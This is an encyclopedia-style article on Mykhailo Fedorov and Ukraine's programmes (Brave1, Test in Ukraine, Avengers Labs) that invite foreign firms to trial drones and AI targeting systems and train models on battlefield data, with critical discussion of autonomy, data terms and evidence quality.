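# Mykhailo Fedorov and Ukraine's invitation to foreign firms to test AI weapons

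## How Fedorov's ministry came to offer Ukraine as a place to test weapons, 2022 to 2024

Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian politician and former advertising entrepreneur, led Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation from 2019 to January 2026, then the Ministry of Defence until his dismissal in July 2026. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, he and other officials invited foreign companies to try new military technology in the war, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI). They first made the invitation informally, at meetings and conferences. In 2025 it became a formal programme, Test in Ukraine, and in 2026 it expanded to include battlefield data for training AI. The Ukrainian government argues that a sovereign state under attack may consent to such trials.

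Fedorov's background is in marketing. He comes from Vasylivka, a southern town that Russian forces occupied in 2022, and founded a digital agency called SMMSTUDIO, one of hundreds like it in Ukraine, according to Zhartovska in *During the war, “Diia” became the main app for Ukrainians*. Volodymyr Zelensky hired him to run social media advertising for the 2019 presidential campaign, then put Fedorov, then 28, in charge of a new ministry for moving government services online. He has never served in the military, as Kramer (2026) notes in *Enter the killer robots*. The ministry's best-known product was Diia, a phone app for official documents, taxes and benefits.

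Before the invasion the ministry had four lines of work, none of them related to weapons: online services, internet access, digital skills and the digital economy. In autumn 2022 Zhartovska found that it had 200 employees, had added military technology as a fifth line, and faced a budget cut of 86 per cent. The ministry also had contacts at technology companies. Fedorov had pursued SpaceX for its Starlink satellite terminals since the ministry's creation, and persuaded the company three days before the invasion. His staff also lobbied Google, Apple and Netflix to suspend their services in Russia. The army now needed satellite links, imagery, small drones and data analysis. Commercial companies sold much of this, and the ministry already knew many of them.

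The ministry could also move faster than the army's own buyers because its drone project bypassed the bureaucracy of regular procurement, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine’s prodigy minister is innovating the battlefield*. Fedorov believed in the method, which his former adviser Anton Melnyk described in The Star's *The data-driven defence minister* (2026) as doing "everything asymmetrical that is in your power" when your country is under attack.

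### Three kinds of military AI

An AI weapon is any weapon or targeting system that uses machine learning to find, identify, follow or strike targets, whether or not a person approves the strike.

Some of the software only proposes targets, which it finds by analyzing satellite pictures, drone video and reports from the ground. Officers decide whether to attack. They may notice if the software is wrong, depending on how much time they have and how much they trust it.

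Other software runs on the drone itself. Target recognition helps a pilot spot targets such as a camouflaged tank in a forest. With last-stage guidance, or "pixel-lock", the pilot marks a target on the video, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it for the end of the flight. The drone can then hit the target even if jamming has cut the pilot's radio link, in which case the pilot who chose the target may be unable to call off the strike.

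It is hard to establish how far Ukraine has got with weapons that search an area, select a target and strike it without anyone approving that particular strike. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, from October 2025, describes Ukrainian strike drones that increasingly detect, track and hit equipment without human intervention. Kramer, writing from Kyiv seven months later, judged AI in Ukrainian weapons to be in its infancy and most useful for target recognition. Both can be right if few models are autonomous. In April 2023, Fedorov told Ukrinform for *In a few years, defense technology companies worth more than a billion* (2023) that AI on drones existed but was "not a mass phenomenon". Most of the military AI that foreign companies brought to Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 was therefore probably software for analysing intelligence.

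### Palantir and the first summer

In the first months of the invasion, Ukrainian officials took whatever anyone offered, including cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, face-recognition software from the US company Clearview AI, and a stream of experimental drones, cameras and jamming kits. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Fedorov's deputy Alex Bornyakov told Bergengruen (2024) for the TIME cover story *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*.

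Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, crossed the Polish border into Ukraine on foot on 1 June 2022. Palantir is a US data-analysis company whose customers include the FBI and the Department of Defense. Karp met Zelensky and Fedorov in Kyiv the next day, the first head of a large Western company to do so since the invasion, and offered to open an office and supply Palantir's software. In the official account from the President of Ukraine (2022), Fedorov called attracting top international companies "one of our priorities today" and said that Palantir's help would strengthen the army.

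The software combines classified data, some of it from allied governments, with drone video, commercial satellite images, thermal images, radar that sees through cloud, and reports from people on the ground. AI models then give officers options for striking Russian positions, and the officers decide or pass the positions on to commanders in the field. According to Palantir, the models improve with each strike. If so, every strike also tests and refines a product the company sells elsewhere.

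Ukraine paid nothing for this, although Bergengruen reports that partner countries put in tens of millions to offset the cost. Palantir gained a better reputation and experience that Karp said it could not get "in a domestic context". In May 2023 it signed a memorandum with Fedorov's ministry on defence and reconstruction, and by early 2024 more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies used its products, for clearing mines and documenting war crimes as well as for fighting. Karp, whose company sells the software, claimed that it was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in November 2022: "The tech bros aren't helping us too much." He was talking about who was winning the war rather than who was finding the targets, so his remark does not directly contradict Karp's.

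### The Army of Drones

A month after Karp's visit, the ministry began buying hardware. On 1 July 2022 it launched the Army of Drones with the General Staff and UNITED24, the state's fundraising platform (Petrenko, 2022, *Ukraine gathers an army of drones*). TechUkraine's *The Army of Drones Anniversary* also lists the Ministry of Defence and the state communications service among the founders. Fedorov credited the idea to Zelensky. The project was meant to buy, repair and replace drones, and to train pilots. Its first target was 200 reconnaissance drones and thousands of simple ones.

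Donors gave more than UAH 84 million on the first day, by UNITED24's count, and UAH 751 million (about $20 million) by early August. The first UAH 260 million went into contracts for 20 Fly Eye reconnaissance drones with two control stations, 78 Matrice multicopters, and ground systems for 20 Warmate attack drones, according to Espreso (2022). By April 2023 the collection had become a state programme, and Fedorov reported more than 7,000 trained operators and contracts worth over UAH 4.1 billion for more than 3,800 drone systems.

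It also involved the ministry in how new weapons are tested. Drones needed a licence for battlefield use, and new Ukrainian models usually had none because they had not passed military tests. Fedorov told The Kyiv Independent in autumn 2022 that he would try to speed up the tests and the licensing.

The programme later added a scheme that rewards units for combat results. Vilni Media's *Ukraine's Startup Playbook for Modern Warfare* (2025) dates its start to August 2024, while Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* dates it to late 2024. Units submit video of their strikes and earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for each weapon or vehicle they destroy. Since August 2025, units have earned these points for hits confirmed in DELTA, Ukraine's own battlefield management system, and have exchanged them for drones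 and jamming equipment on an online marketplace, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency behind the marketplace, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, counts more than 400 units in the updated scheme and UAH 33 billion of orders in under a year. Combat results therefore affect manufacturers' sales, since the units that score the hits also choose what to order.

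### From asking for donations to offering a testing ground

Bornyakov told Bergengruen that in the summer of 2022 the ministry decided it could not keep relying on gifts and should "send a message that it's not about donations." Its new pitch was that the best way to help Ukraine was to invest in it. Officials first made this pitch in July at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Lugano, Switzerland. They took Israel's start-up industry as their model and presented Ukraine's 300,000 technology workers as the asset. Silicon Valley investors set up a fund for Ukrainian start-ups, which one of its founding partners said was not a charity. Fedorov and Bornyakov widened tax breaks for defence companies and took the pitch to London, San Francisco, Toronto, Brussels, Davos and Dubai.

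The open offer to test weapons dates from the same month and came from the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, rather than from Fedorov. On 19 July 2022 Reznikov told an Atlantic Council audience that Ukraine was "essentially a testing ground" and that "we are inviting arms manufacturers to test the new products here", according to the fuller transcript in The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*. Under his offer, manufacturers would supply the equipment, Ukraine would use it against a modern army with its own jamming and air defences, and the manufacturers would learn how it performed. *Ukraine's defense minister* (Peleschuk 2022) also records the example he gave, the Krab, a Polish self-propelled howitzer.

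In October 2022, Fedorov told a NATO conference in Norfolk, Virginia, that Ukraine was "the best test ground" because there "we have the opportunity to test all hypotheses in battle". Jakes (2022) quoted him in the New York Times article *For Western Weapons, the Ukraine War Is a Beta Test*. Its examples of such testing were DELTA, explosive-laden remote-controlled boats, Lithuanian drone-jamming guns and a German air-defence system that Germany's own forces had yet to use. The article says little about AI, but it also quotes Dalia Grybauskaite, a former president of Lithuania, who called the arrangement shameful for her because "Ukrainians are paying with their lives for these exercises for us".

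Reznikov returned to the subject in July 2023, two months after Ukrainian crews used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, one of Russia's most advanced missiles. He told the Financial Times for its *Military briefing* (2023) that allies could now see whether their weapons worked and whether they needed upgrading. For the world's arms industry, he said in remarks that Business Insider also carried, "you can't invent a better testing ground". Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, said in the same briefing that the testing had also exposed many of the West's capabilities to Russia and China, and that the West would have to change how some of its equipment works.

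By the time Fedorov spoke to Bergengruen for the February 2024 article, his goals had expanded beyond the front line. "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab," he said.

### Brave1

By early 2023 start-ups were sending the ministry more proposals than it could handle. The ministry responded with Brave1, a defence-technology cluster that officials presented in Kyiv on 26 April 2023. Its founders were four ministries (Digital Transformation, Defence, Economy, and Strategic Industries), the General Staff, and the National Security and Defence Council. Fedorov said work on the idea had begun before the full-scale invasion.

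A developer registers a product or an idea on the Brave1 website, and experts assess it and decide whether to award a grant. The military bodies can also see the submissions, choose projects and help test them. Other support included military expertise, testing at training grounds, help with finding components, and patents, according to Bornyakov in TechUkraine's *BRAVE1* (2023). The starting budget was UAH 50 million (about $1.4 million), which Fedorov thought enough for the first grants. He told Ukrinform that he wanted to turn the government into "a venture investor" and leave the rest to private money. Two years later, Brave1 had made more than 540 grants worth UAH 2.2 billion, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*.

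Fedorov's office told Bergengruen that by early 2024 Brave1 had received more than 1,145 submissions, and that hundreds of the products were being tested on the battlefield. The figure is a poor measure of AI development or foreign participation, because it includes drones, jam-resistant radios, demining equipment and software patches as well as an AI tool for transcribing Russian military jargon, and because the founders had designed Brave1 chiefly for Ukrainian developers.

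Officials also used the word "testing" loosely. Bornyakov's mention of training grounds suggests a near-combat trial, in which a crew tries a product under simulated front-line conditions with no enemy present. Fedorov's reference to hypotheses "in battle" means combat use against Russian soldiers, sometimes near civilians, where a faulty target-recognition model may kill the wrong person rather than just waste an afternoon.

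### Why Kyiv made the offer, and why it grew choosier

Ukraine's first aim was survival. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, described the summer of 2022 as "a question of pure survival", and a government in that position has little reason to turn anything away. A separate aim was to get foreign technology that Ukraine could neither make nor buy in time. In exchange for it, Reznikov offered foreign companies and armies evidence they could not get at home of how their products performed against the Russian army.

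Officials also spoke openly of their hope for a post-war arms industry. At the Brave1 launch, the deputy economy minister Ihor Fomenko said that "the war gives us a unique opportunity" to create a new military-industrial complex with a place in the global arms market. His superior, Yuliia Svyrydenko, added that for now "we have one main goal: defeat of the aggressor". Ukraine's Ministry of Economy reported both remarks in *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023). Fedorov predicted Ukrainian defence companies worth more than a billion dollars. This aim dates from early in the war, since the Lugano pitch came less than five months into the invasion. But it is less a matter of necessity than the other aims, and it gives Kyiv a reason to see foreign firms as competitors as well as helpers.

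As the offer succeeded, Ukrainian officials became much more selective about which companies they allowed near the front to refine a product. Testing in Ukraine had become a selling point. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian start-ups, told Bergengruen that at one European defence conference nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. The Turkish drone maker Baykar put nearly $100 million into a research and manufacturing centre in Ukraine, and Germany's Quantum Systems announced a development centre in Kyiv. Officials also wanted to keep valuable battlefield data for Ukraine's own industry. After a meeting with officials in Kyiv, a senior Palantir executive described their new message as "you're lucky to be here". Foreign companies got a formal way to apply only in July 2025, when Brave1 opened its Test in Ukraine programme.

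## Test in Ukraine: how the 2025 programme works and what it has produced

Brave1 opened Test in Ukraine in mid-July 2025 at LANDEURO, a conference that the Association of the United States Army held in Wiesbaden, Germany. *Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to LANDEURO audience* (Whitaker, 2025) reports that Fedorov could not attend and sent a recorded video. His adviser Giorgi Tskhakaia told the audience in person, "Let's test everything in Ukraine." Reznikov had said much the same three years earlier, but foreign firms could now apply through a website and had a procedure to follow.

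Brave1 asked for aerial, ground and naval drones, electronic warfare equipment and "AI-driven technologies", according to the government's announcement in Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, gave Reuters a more specific list, published in Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*. AI-guided systems were near the top, along with new air defences, drones that intercept other drones, and anything that could stop Russian glide bombs. Ukraine also wanted AI guidance to make howitzers more accurate. The risks of these uses differ considerably, since a misdirected howitzer shell may hit people, while an interceptor that locks on to the wrong object in the sky will often destroy only itself.

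### From application to report

A firm applies on Brave1's website. It has to supply a price, good photographs and video, technical specifications and an explanation of what the product is good for, a spokesperson told the arms-fair news service DSEI Gateway (*'Test in Ukraine' initiative attracts 45 international companies*, 2025). Brave1 then makes a first assessment of whether the product is suitable and settles the format and conditions of the trial, according to Innovation Agency Lithuania's guide for Lithuanian companies, *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*.

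The firm must then bring the product into Ukraine. Prots writes in *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield* that drones and other military goods need a permit from Ukraine's State Service for Export Control, while other goods enter under ordinary customs rules. Brave1 has published a manual on the subject. The US Commerce Department warns in the International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide* that approval for military or dual-use goods can take up to 90 days after the agency receives the papers.

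A firm can send its own staff to work alongside the soldiers and adjust the product on the spot. Or it can ship the product, train the Ukrainian testers online and leave the rest to Brave1, which reports back on how the product performed and what its users thought of it. In either case, the most useful part of the trial is probably the soldiers' advice on what to change, since they have operated similar equipment against the Russian army.

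Testing breaks things, and the import manual covers that too: the firm may donate damaged equipment to Ukraine or ship it home. The rules on data are harder to make out. Brave1 promises guidance on data protection. Innovation Agency Lithuania advises companies to protect their intellectual property and to check the law beforehand, because information collected in a test may fall under Ukrainian state secrecy or dual-use rules. For a maker of AI this matters more than the fate of a broken drone. Video from a trial is material for training the next version of the model, and the firm may not be free to take it home. (Access to the army's own store of battlefield images is a separate arrangement, which came in 2026.)

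Finally, Brave1 can match the firm with a Ukrainian manufacturer working on something similar so the two can produce it together, Desmarais reports in *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*.

At the launch, Moroz declined to tell Reuters what a trial would cost, how the scheme would work in detail or which companies had signed up. Brave1 has told applicants what to submit but has not explained how it chooses among them, and it has not published the contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who owns the recordings, who pays if a prototype injures a soldier, or whether a firm may refuse to let its product move from the training ground to the front.

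Foreign firms can also test their products outside Test in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence's Iron Range service gives developers free use of military training grounds and an official expert opinion at the end. Foreign manufacturers can apply but must pass extra security checks. Other firms go directly to a military unit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) visited a drone battalion to which private European drone makers send representatives to test products at the front. The battalion was also working with an unnamed US company on new ways to destroy the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Brave1's figures may leave out such arrangements, so they are likely to understate how much foreign technology soldiers have tried in combat.

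### Training ground or front line?

Reuters reported that Ukraine would let foreign companies test weapons on the front line, and Desmarais wrote of tests on the battlefield. In *Want to Test Your Drone in Combat?*, Litnarovych mentioned both "combat zones" and test ranges in "near-combat conditions". The ministry described the tests more narrowly, promising trials at a training ground, in conditions as close to combat as possible and alongside units with combat experience, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches platform for testing Western weapons* (2025).

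The journalists' references to the front line came from official sources, however. Reuters relied on a Brave1 statement, and Fedorov himself advertised the programme as "R&D on the battlefield". Officials had an obvious reason to emphasise the front line, since many countries can offer a firing range.

Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons on Ukraine's battlefields* (2026), published ten months later, gives the clearest account. It reports that firms that secure a permit get a near-combat trial at a proving ground as standard, and that only some also receive data and feedback from combat use.

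Proving grounds and combat produce different evidence about an AI weapon. At a proving ground, testers choose the targets, repeat flights, switch jamming on and off, and stop when something goes wrong. They can count how often the guidance software loses its target and find out why. But they cannot easily reproduce an opponent who uses decoys, changes frequencies and learns from earlier attacks, so a good result is fairly weak evidence that the software will work at the front. In combat the weapon faces a real opponent, but the records are often worse because nobody can drive out afterwards to inspect what the drone hit.

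### Diehl's robot and Occam's software

The first foreign company to go through the programme was Diehl, a German manufacturer best known for the IRIS-T air-defence system. It tested an unmanned ground vehicle at the training ground of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade. When Brave1 presented the programme, it announced that the trial was complete. In a statement carried by Mezha's *Test in Ukraine* (2025), the ministry said that conditions were as close as possible to combat and that Diehl received "clear recommendations" for adapting the vehicle to the front.

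This near-combat trial shows that a large Western manufacturer valued soldiers' feedback enough to travel for it. The trial offers little evidence about AI, because the official accounts do not mention any on the robot. It also offers no evidence about performance, because neither the recommendations nor any measurements are public. It is unclear whether Diehl changed the robot or Ukraine ordered any.

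Occam Industries, a British start-up that develops AI software for drones, arrived with European-made systems to carry the software. A company representative told Business Insider that the software worked in early tests but the equipment was poorly suited to the front line. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers who already build for combat. By late May 2026 the software was running on Ukrainian-made drones and was "headed to the battlefield".

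If Occam had tested only at home, it might have kept improving software that was already good enough when the problem was the drone. The trial identified the problem before anyone depended on the product in combat. Ukraine also benefited, because a local manufacturer now has foreign AI to put on its drones and has replaced the European supplier of the original equipment. But this account comes from the company and the agency that helped it. As of May, the software had not yet been proven in combat, which is the most important test, and the article does not specify whether it picks out targets, steers the drone or does something else.

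In a third example, Brave1 reported in June 2026 that the American start-up Surtr had tested a prototype in Ukraine that looks for FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot flies through an on-board camera. The system uses AI to combine signals from microphones and optical sensors into a single map and calculate the position of airborne targets in real time, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Україні випробували систему для пошуку FPV–дронів від американського стартапу*.

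### How many firms have come

Hrytseniuk announced on 11 August 2025, less than four weeks after the launch, that 45 foreign companies had applied. Most made aerial drones, ground robots, or communication and navigation systems. *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones, AI* (Kohanets, 2025) lists makers of AI systems among the smaller groups, along with makers of lasers, missiles and jamming equipment. The applicants included firms from Australia, North America, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but Brave1 did not name them.

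By 27 May 2026, when Business Insider published its article, hundreds of companies had applied. Hrytseniuk said that dozens were then testing, "including on the battlefield", and that the number was rising.

The gap between hundreds and dozens need not mean that Brave1 rejected most applicants. Some may have finished testing, been waiting for a permit, or withdrawn after applying. More important for judging the AI side of the programme, Hrytseniuk did not say how many products used AI, how many went on from a proving ground to combat use, or how many Ukraine bought. A category such as "aerial drones" can also include AI products, since a drone with last-stage guidance could be listed either there or under AI.

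A trial does not guarantee an order, but the Ministry of Defence can organise trials specifically to choose what to buy. Ukraine's Centre for Journalist Investigations reported that in September 2026 the ministry and Brave1 ran a large trial of drones with last-stage guidance against moving ground targets, to buy the most effective ones quickly.

Applications will now be a poorer guide to firms' own enthusiasm, because the government has tied grants to the programme. In June 2026 it set rules for Brave International, a group of joint funds to which Ukraine and a partner country contribute equally. Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko announced that every product the funds support must go through Test in Ukraine, and that the first funds total more than €100 million, in a post quoted by Економічна правда's *Інновації у ОПК*. The first contest with NATO, for defences against drones and other air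 attacks, opened in late July. It offers up to €1 million to a team of one Ukrainian firm and one from a NATO country, and also requires a trial, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026).

### Airbus and the move towards the front

On 1 July 2026 Airbus Defence and Space signed a memorandum of understanding with Brave1. Airbus called the agreement Brave1's first strategic industrial partnership with a Western firm. Joint task forces will work on projects ranging from early research to modernising equipment already in service. Airbus (2026) says it will bring its technologies into Test in Ukraine for "intensive live frontline co-testing", and that performance data will go straight back to its developers.

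If Airbus means the phrase literally, its plan to learn from products in combat use goes well beyond what Diehl did a year earlier, when it took a robot to a training centre. But the memorandum is a statement of intent, and the announcement names no product, gives no date for a first trial and does not mention AI. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*, Brave1 announced an agreement with the Swedish manufacturer Saab at about the same time, at an event where it also named AI as one of three fields it wants Ukrainian developers to concentrate on.

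### What the label is worth

Moroz said that Ukraine learns "what technologies are available" and companies learn what works at the front. Ukraine can also keep damaged equipment that a firm donates, and its manufacturers meet foreign partners they might not otherwise have reached.

Hrytseniuk told Business Insider that companies can afterwards market their products as tested in Ukraine and, in some cases, combat-proven. Fairlamb had noticed the value of such a label at a European defence conference before the programme existed, and officials elsewhere have since added to that value. The International Trade Administration recommends Ukraine to American exporters as a "unique opportunity to battle-test weapons" and mentions Test in Ukraine by name. Defense One's *Test your arms and gear in Ukraine, NATO's military chief urges companies* (2025), published on 28 August, reports that General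 Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, urged companies that hope to sell new products to NATO allies to find Ukrainian partners and "do some real-world testing".

"Tested in Ukraine" can describe a robot tried only at a training centre, a drone that flew against Russian positions, or a product that failed, so buyers have reason to be careful with the label. The test report would show which applies, but it goes to the manufacturer, which has a strong incentive to show customers only the favourable parts. A trial of an AI weapon may also reveal little about the version sold months later, because a software update can change how the weapon recognises targets.

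### Too slow for the front

Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, complained to Business Insider in May 2026 that most Western firms cannot keep up. Ukrainian manufacturers often update a drone every three months and send it back into combat. Many Western firms change a product only after long testing and review, and some that came to Ukraine have spent many months refining their products while the war changed. Vyskub could think of only one Western company ready to "work in Ukrainian realities", and did not name it. Soldiers at Kyiv Defense Tech Week that spring gave companies three to four months to make a product work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong—and right* (2026).

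Grynkewich had been blunter the previous August, when he said that some of the few companies that had tried testing in Ukraine had learned a lot and others had "decided to go home because they can't compete in that environment". Test in Ukraine was then six weeks old, so he was probably talking mostly about firms that had come by other routes, and his remark is better evidence of how difficult front-line conditions are for Western products than of any fault in the programme. Still, the shortage of firms willing to persist seems to have lasted. In a War on the Rocks interview with Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), of the Kyiv-based Snake Island Institute, the interviewer still assumed that many Western companies talk about testing in Ukraine but few do it consistently.

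Vyskub's remedy was for Western companies to keep full-time representatives in Ukraine, but one of the programme's main attractions is that they can instead send a prototype to Brave1 and wait for the report. A firm that does this may get good advice, but only once, and about a version that Ukrainian competitors would replace within three months. Ukraine is also responsible for part of the delay. If the import permit takes the full 90 days, a foreign firm loses an entire Ukrainian update cycle before its product crosses the border.

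## Battlefield data for foreign AI, and Fedorov's move from minister to businessman, 2026

Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026 and brought a team of advisers and data analysts with him. Until then he had offered foreign firms a place to try their products. His new ministry controlled the video that Ukrainian drones had recorded over four years of war, and by mid-March he was offering firms that footage as well.

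His plan for the war, which Zelensky endorsed, was called Air, Land, Economy. As Kramer describes it, Ukraine would intercept at least 95 per cent of incoming drones and missiles, kill or seriously injure more soldiers than Moscow could recruit, and blow up Russia's oil export terminals. Fedorov wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000. Ukraine's army is outnumbered, so he wanted machines to do as much of the fighting as possible.

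### "The new nuclear weapons"

In an interview Kramer published in May, Fedorov said that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be protected. He expected that robots would eventually do all of the fighting, against one another, and that no people would remain in the "kill zone", the miles-wide strip along the front where drones threaten anything that moves.

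The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because even a few can devastate an attacker, and the states that have them guard the know-how. Autonomous drones are cheap, many countries are developing them, and Fedorov was offering allies battlefield data to train them on. If both sides in a war have them, protection depends on whose are better in a given month. His other argument, that a machine at the front can spare a Ukrainian soldier, is stronger and does not depend on the comparison.

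Human rights groups oppose the use of AI in lethal weapons. Fedorov replied that "the risks are not as high as you think", and aides added that the technology mostly identified military equipment rather than soldiers. Some Ukrainian commanders objected instead that talk of a rapid change to unmanned war did not reflect the reality of the trenches.

In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said it was working with more foreign companies because it wanted computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. It also reported that new interceptor drones were already destroying Shaheds autonomously. That is probably the easiest use of autonomous weapons to defend, since a Shahed carries no crew.

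### What is in Avengers Labs

The team behind DELTA built Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training AI models on labelled battlefield images. Daylight and thermal cameras on Ukrainian drones record the images, and most reach the platform through DELTA. The ministry removes identifying information and delays the images' release so that they do not endanger troops still fighting, according to YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026).

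Sources disagree about the size of the archive. Kramer wrote of more than five million annotated videos. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gives five million annotated frames, or single still images, and this is the figure to use because the ministry runs the archive. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, but at 25 frames a second they would last only about 56 hours. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, gives a much larger figure of two million hours of drone footage, with more than five terabytes added each day. This probably measures the raw video, most of which is unlabelled.

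To annotate a frame, a person or a program typically draws a box around each object and names it. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones among the targets. Because the list includes infantry, companies can train models to find people as well as equipment. The aides' assurance about military equipment describes only how Ukraine mostly used the technology in May.

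To train a model, a developer gives it a frame and has it predict what the objects are and where. The training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model slightly to make its next prediction closer. After many repetitions, the developer tests the model on frames that were not used in training. Wrong labels can train the model to make errors, and the ministry does not explain in its announcement who labels the frames or how it checks the labels.

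Combat footage is valuable because it shows targets as a drone's camera records them, which ordinary photographs of tanks rarely do. A tank may appear as a few grey pixels under a camouflage net or as a warm engine at night, and the video link may be failing. The footage also shows how people and machines behave under attack. UNITED24 Media gives the examples of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. The ministry says private companies would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of this scale and quality. But the images come from one war, so a foreign army that expects to fight elsewhere, against other equipment, would have to retest any model trained on them.

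### Training a model without taking the data

A company applies through a website. The ministry checks that the company's owners and managers have no ties to Russia, and that the company owns no business there, is not under sanctions, and is not located or operating in occupied territory. None of these four criteria covers what the finished model will do. The full terms are in Cabinet of Ministers Resolution No. 310, adopted in March 2026.

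An approved company signs a licence agreement with the ministry and trains its model inside the platform. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data* explains that the company works with the labelled material but has no direct access to the sensitive databases behind it. The company also cannot download the images or move them elsewhere, but the trained model has to leave the platform to be used on a drone. In return for granting access, Ukraine receives the models that companies produce from the data, according to Kramer. Fedorov called this "a win-win approach".

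The exchange is more favourable to Ukraine than its early deals with technology companies, in which it mostly received what the firms chose to give. Kramer does not describe the terms that determine how favourable it is. Ukraine might receive only the finished model, or also the right to alter it, install it on Ukrainian manufacturers' drones and get later versions. Later versions are important because drones change every three months and the Russians change their camouflage and decoys in response.

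The ban on downloads stops a company from copying the archive, but the company can still keep what its model learned from the data, which is the useful part. If the company later sells the model to a third country, Ukraine has to rely on the licence and export controls.

### What the ministry's 70 per cent leaves out

The ministry used the dataset to train its own detection system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA. It says the system finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. YAC News reports that the ministry also says AI tools built on the data have cut the time analysts spend searching photographs and video for targets by up to 90 per cent.

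Engineers call the first figure recall, the share of real targets that the software finds. They also measure precision, the share of its detections that are correct, but the ministry gives no figure for that. Suppose the software finds 70 of 100 tanks. If it also marks 10 tractors as tanks, its precision is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. If it marks 70 tractors, its precision falls to 50 per cent, while its recall is still 70 per cent. An analyst who checks each detection loses a few seconds on a tractor, but a drone that acts on its own detections may destroy the tractor.

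The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists both kinds of use among the most common for models trained on the dataset. One is last-stage guidance towards a target that an operator has picked. In the other, an unmanned system enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". This shows that the ministry sees autonomous search as a purpose of the data it offers to foreign partners. However, "mission logic" could mean striking the target or only reporting it, so the description does not prove that Ukraine routinely lets drones choose whom to attack.

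### From the March offer to the British agreement

Fedorov announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could train drone software on Ukraine's battlefield data. Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* that foreign governments and companies had been asking for the data, and that Ukraine wanted to keep its allies interested and paying in the fifth year of the war. Svyrydenko, then prime minister, called the arrangement "a new format of cooperation", according to Interfax-Ukraine.

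About 20 companies had expressed interest by May, but Ukrainian firms gained access first. By late September, more than 30 Ukrainian firms were using the platform, and three products they had developed there were in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*.

The United Kingdom became the first foreign partner. Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a declaration on AI in Kyiv on 24 August. According to the UK Government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, Britain would get access to Avengers Labs, and Ukraine would get help from British universities, researchers and technology companies.

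The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* provides for cooperation between the two governments, between companies, and between universities. Each country keeps sovereignty over its own data, and the two may share the results with trusted allies if both agree. The declaration mentions "co-developed models" but does not include Fedorov's condition that Ukraine receive every model trained on its data. It creates no legal obligations, so Ukraine's protection depends on its licences with individual companies.

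Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, took part in the first two pilot projects. One project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders. It was about to go into use at a British military site to detect protesters and people trying to spy on the base. The government suggested that airports, prisons and railways might use it later. The other project explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Neither project was a targeting system, though the chips could end up in weapons as well as many other products.

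The cable project shows that data from a war for national survival can quickly be used for purposes far removed from that war. Ukrainians who accept sharing combat data to defeat Russia might object to its use to keep protesters away from a British base.

A defence source confirmed on 27 August that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). On 25 September the two defence ministries announced that up to 12 British companies would get access after a competition run by Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Task Force. The competition covers autonomous target recognition and drone swarms that a few operators can direct. It favours systems that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail, which is also when a person is least able to intervene.

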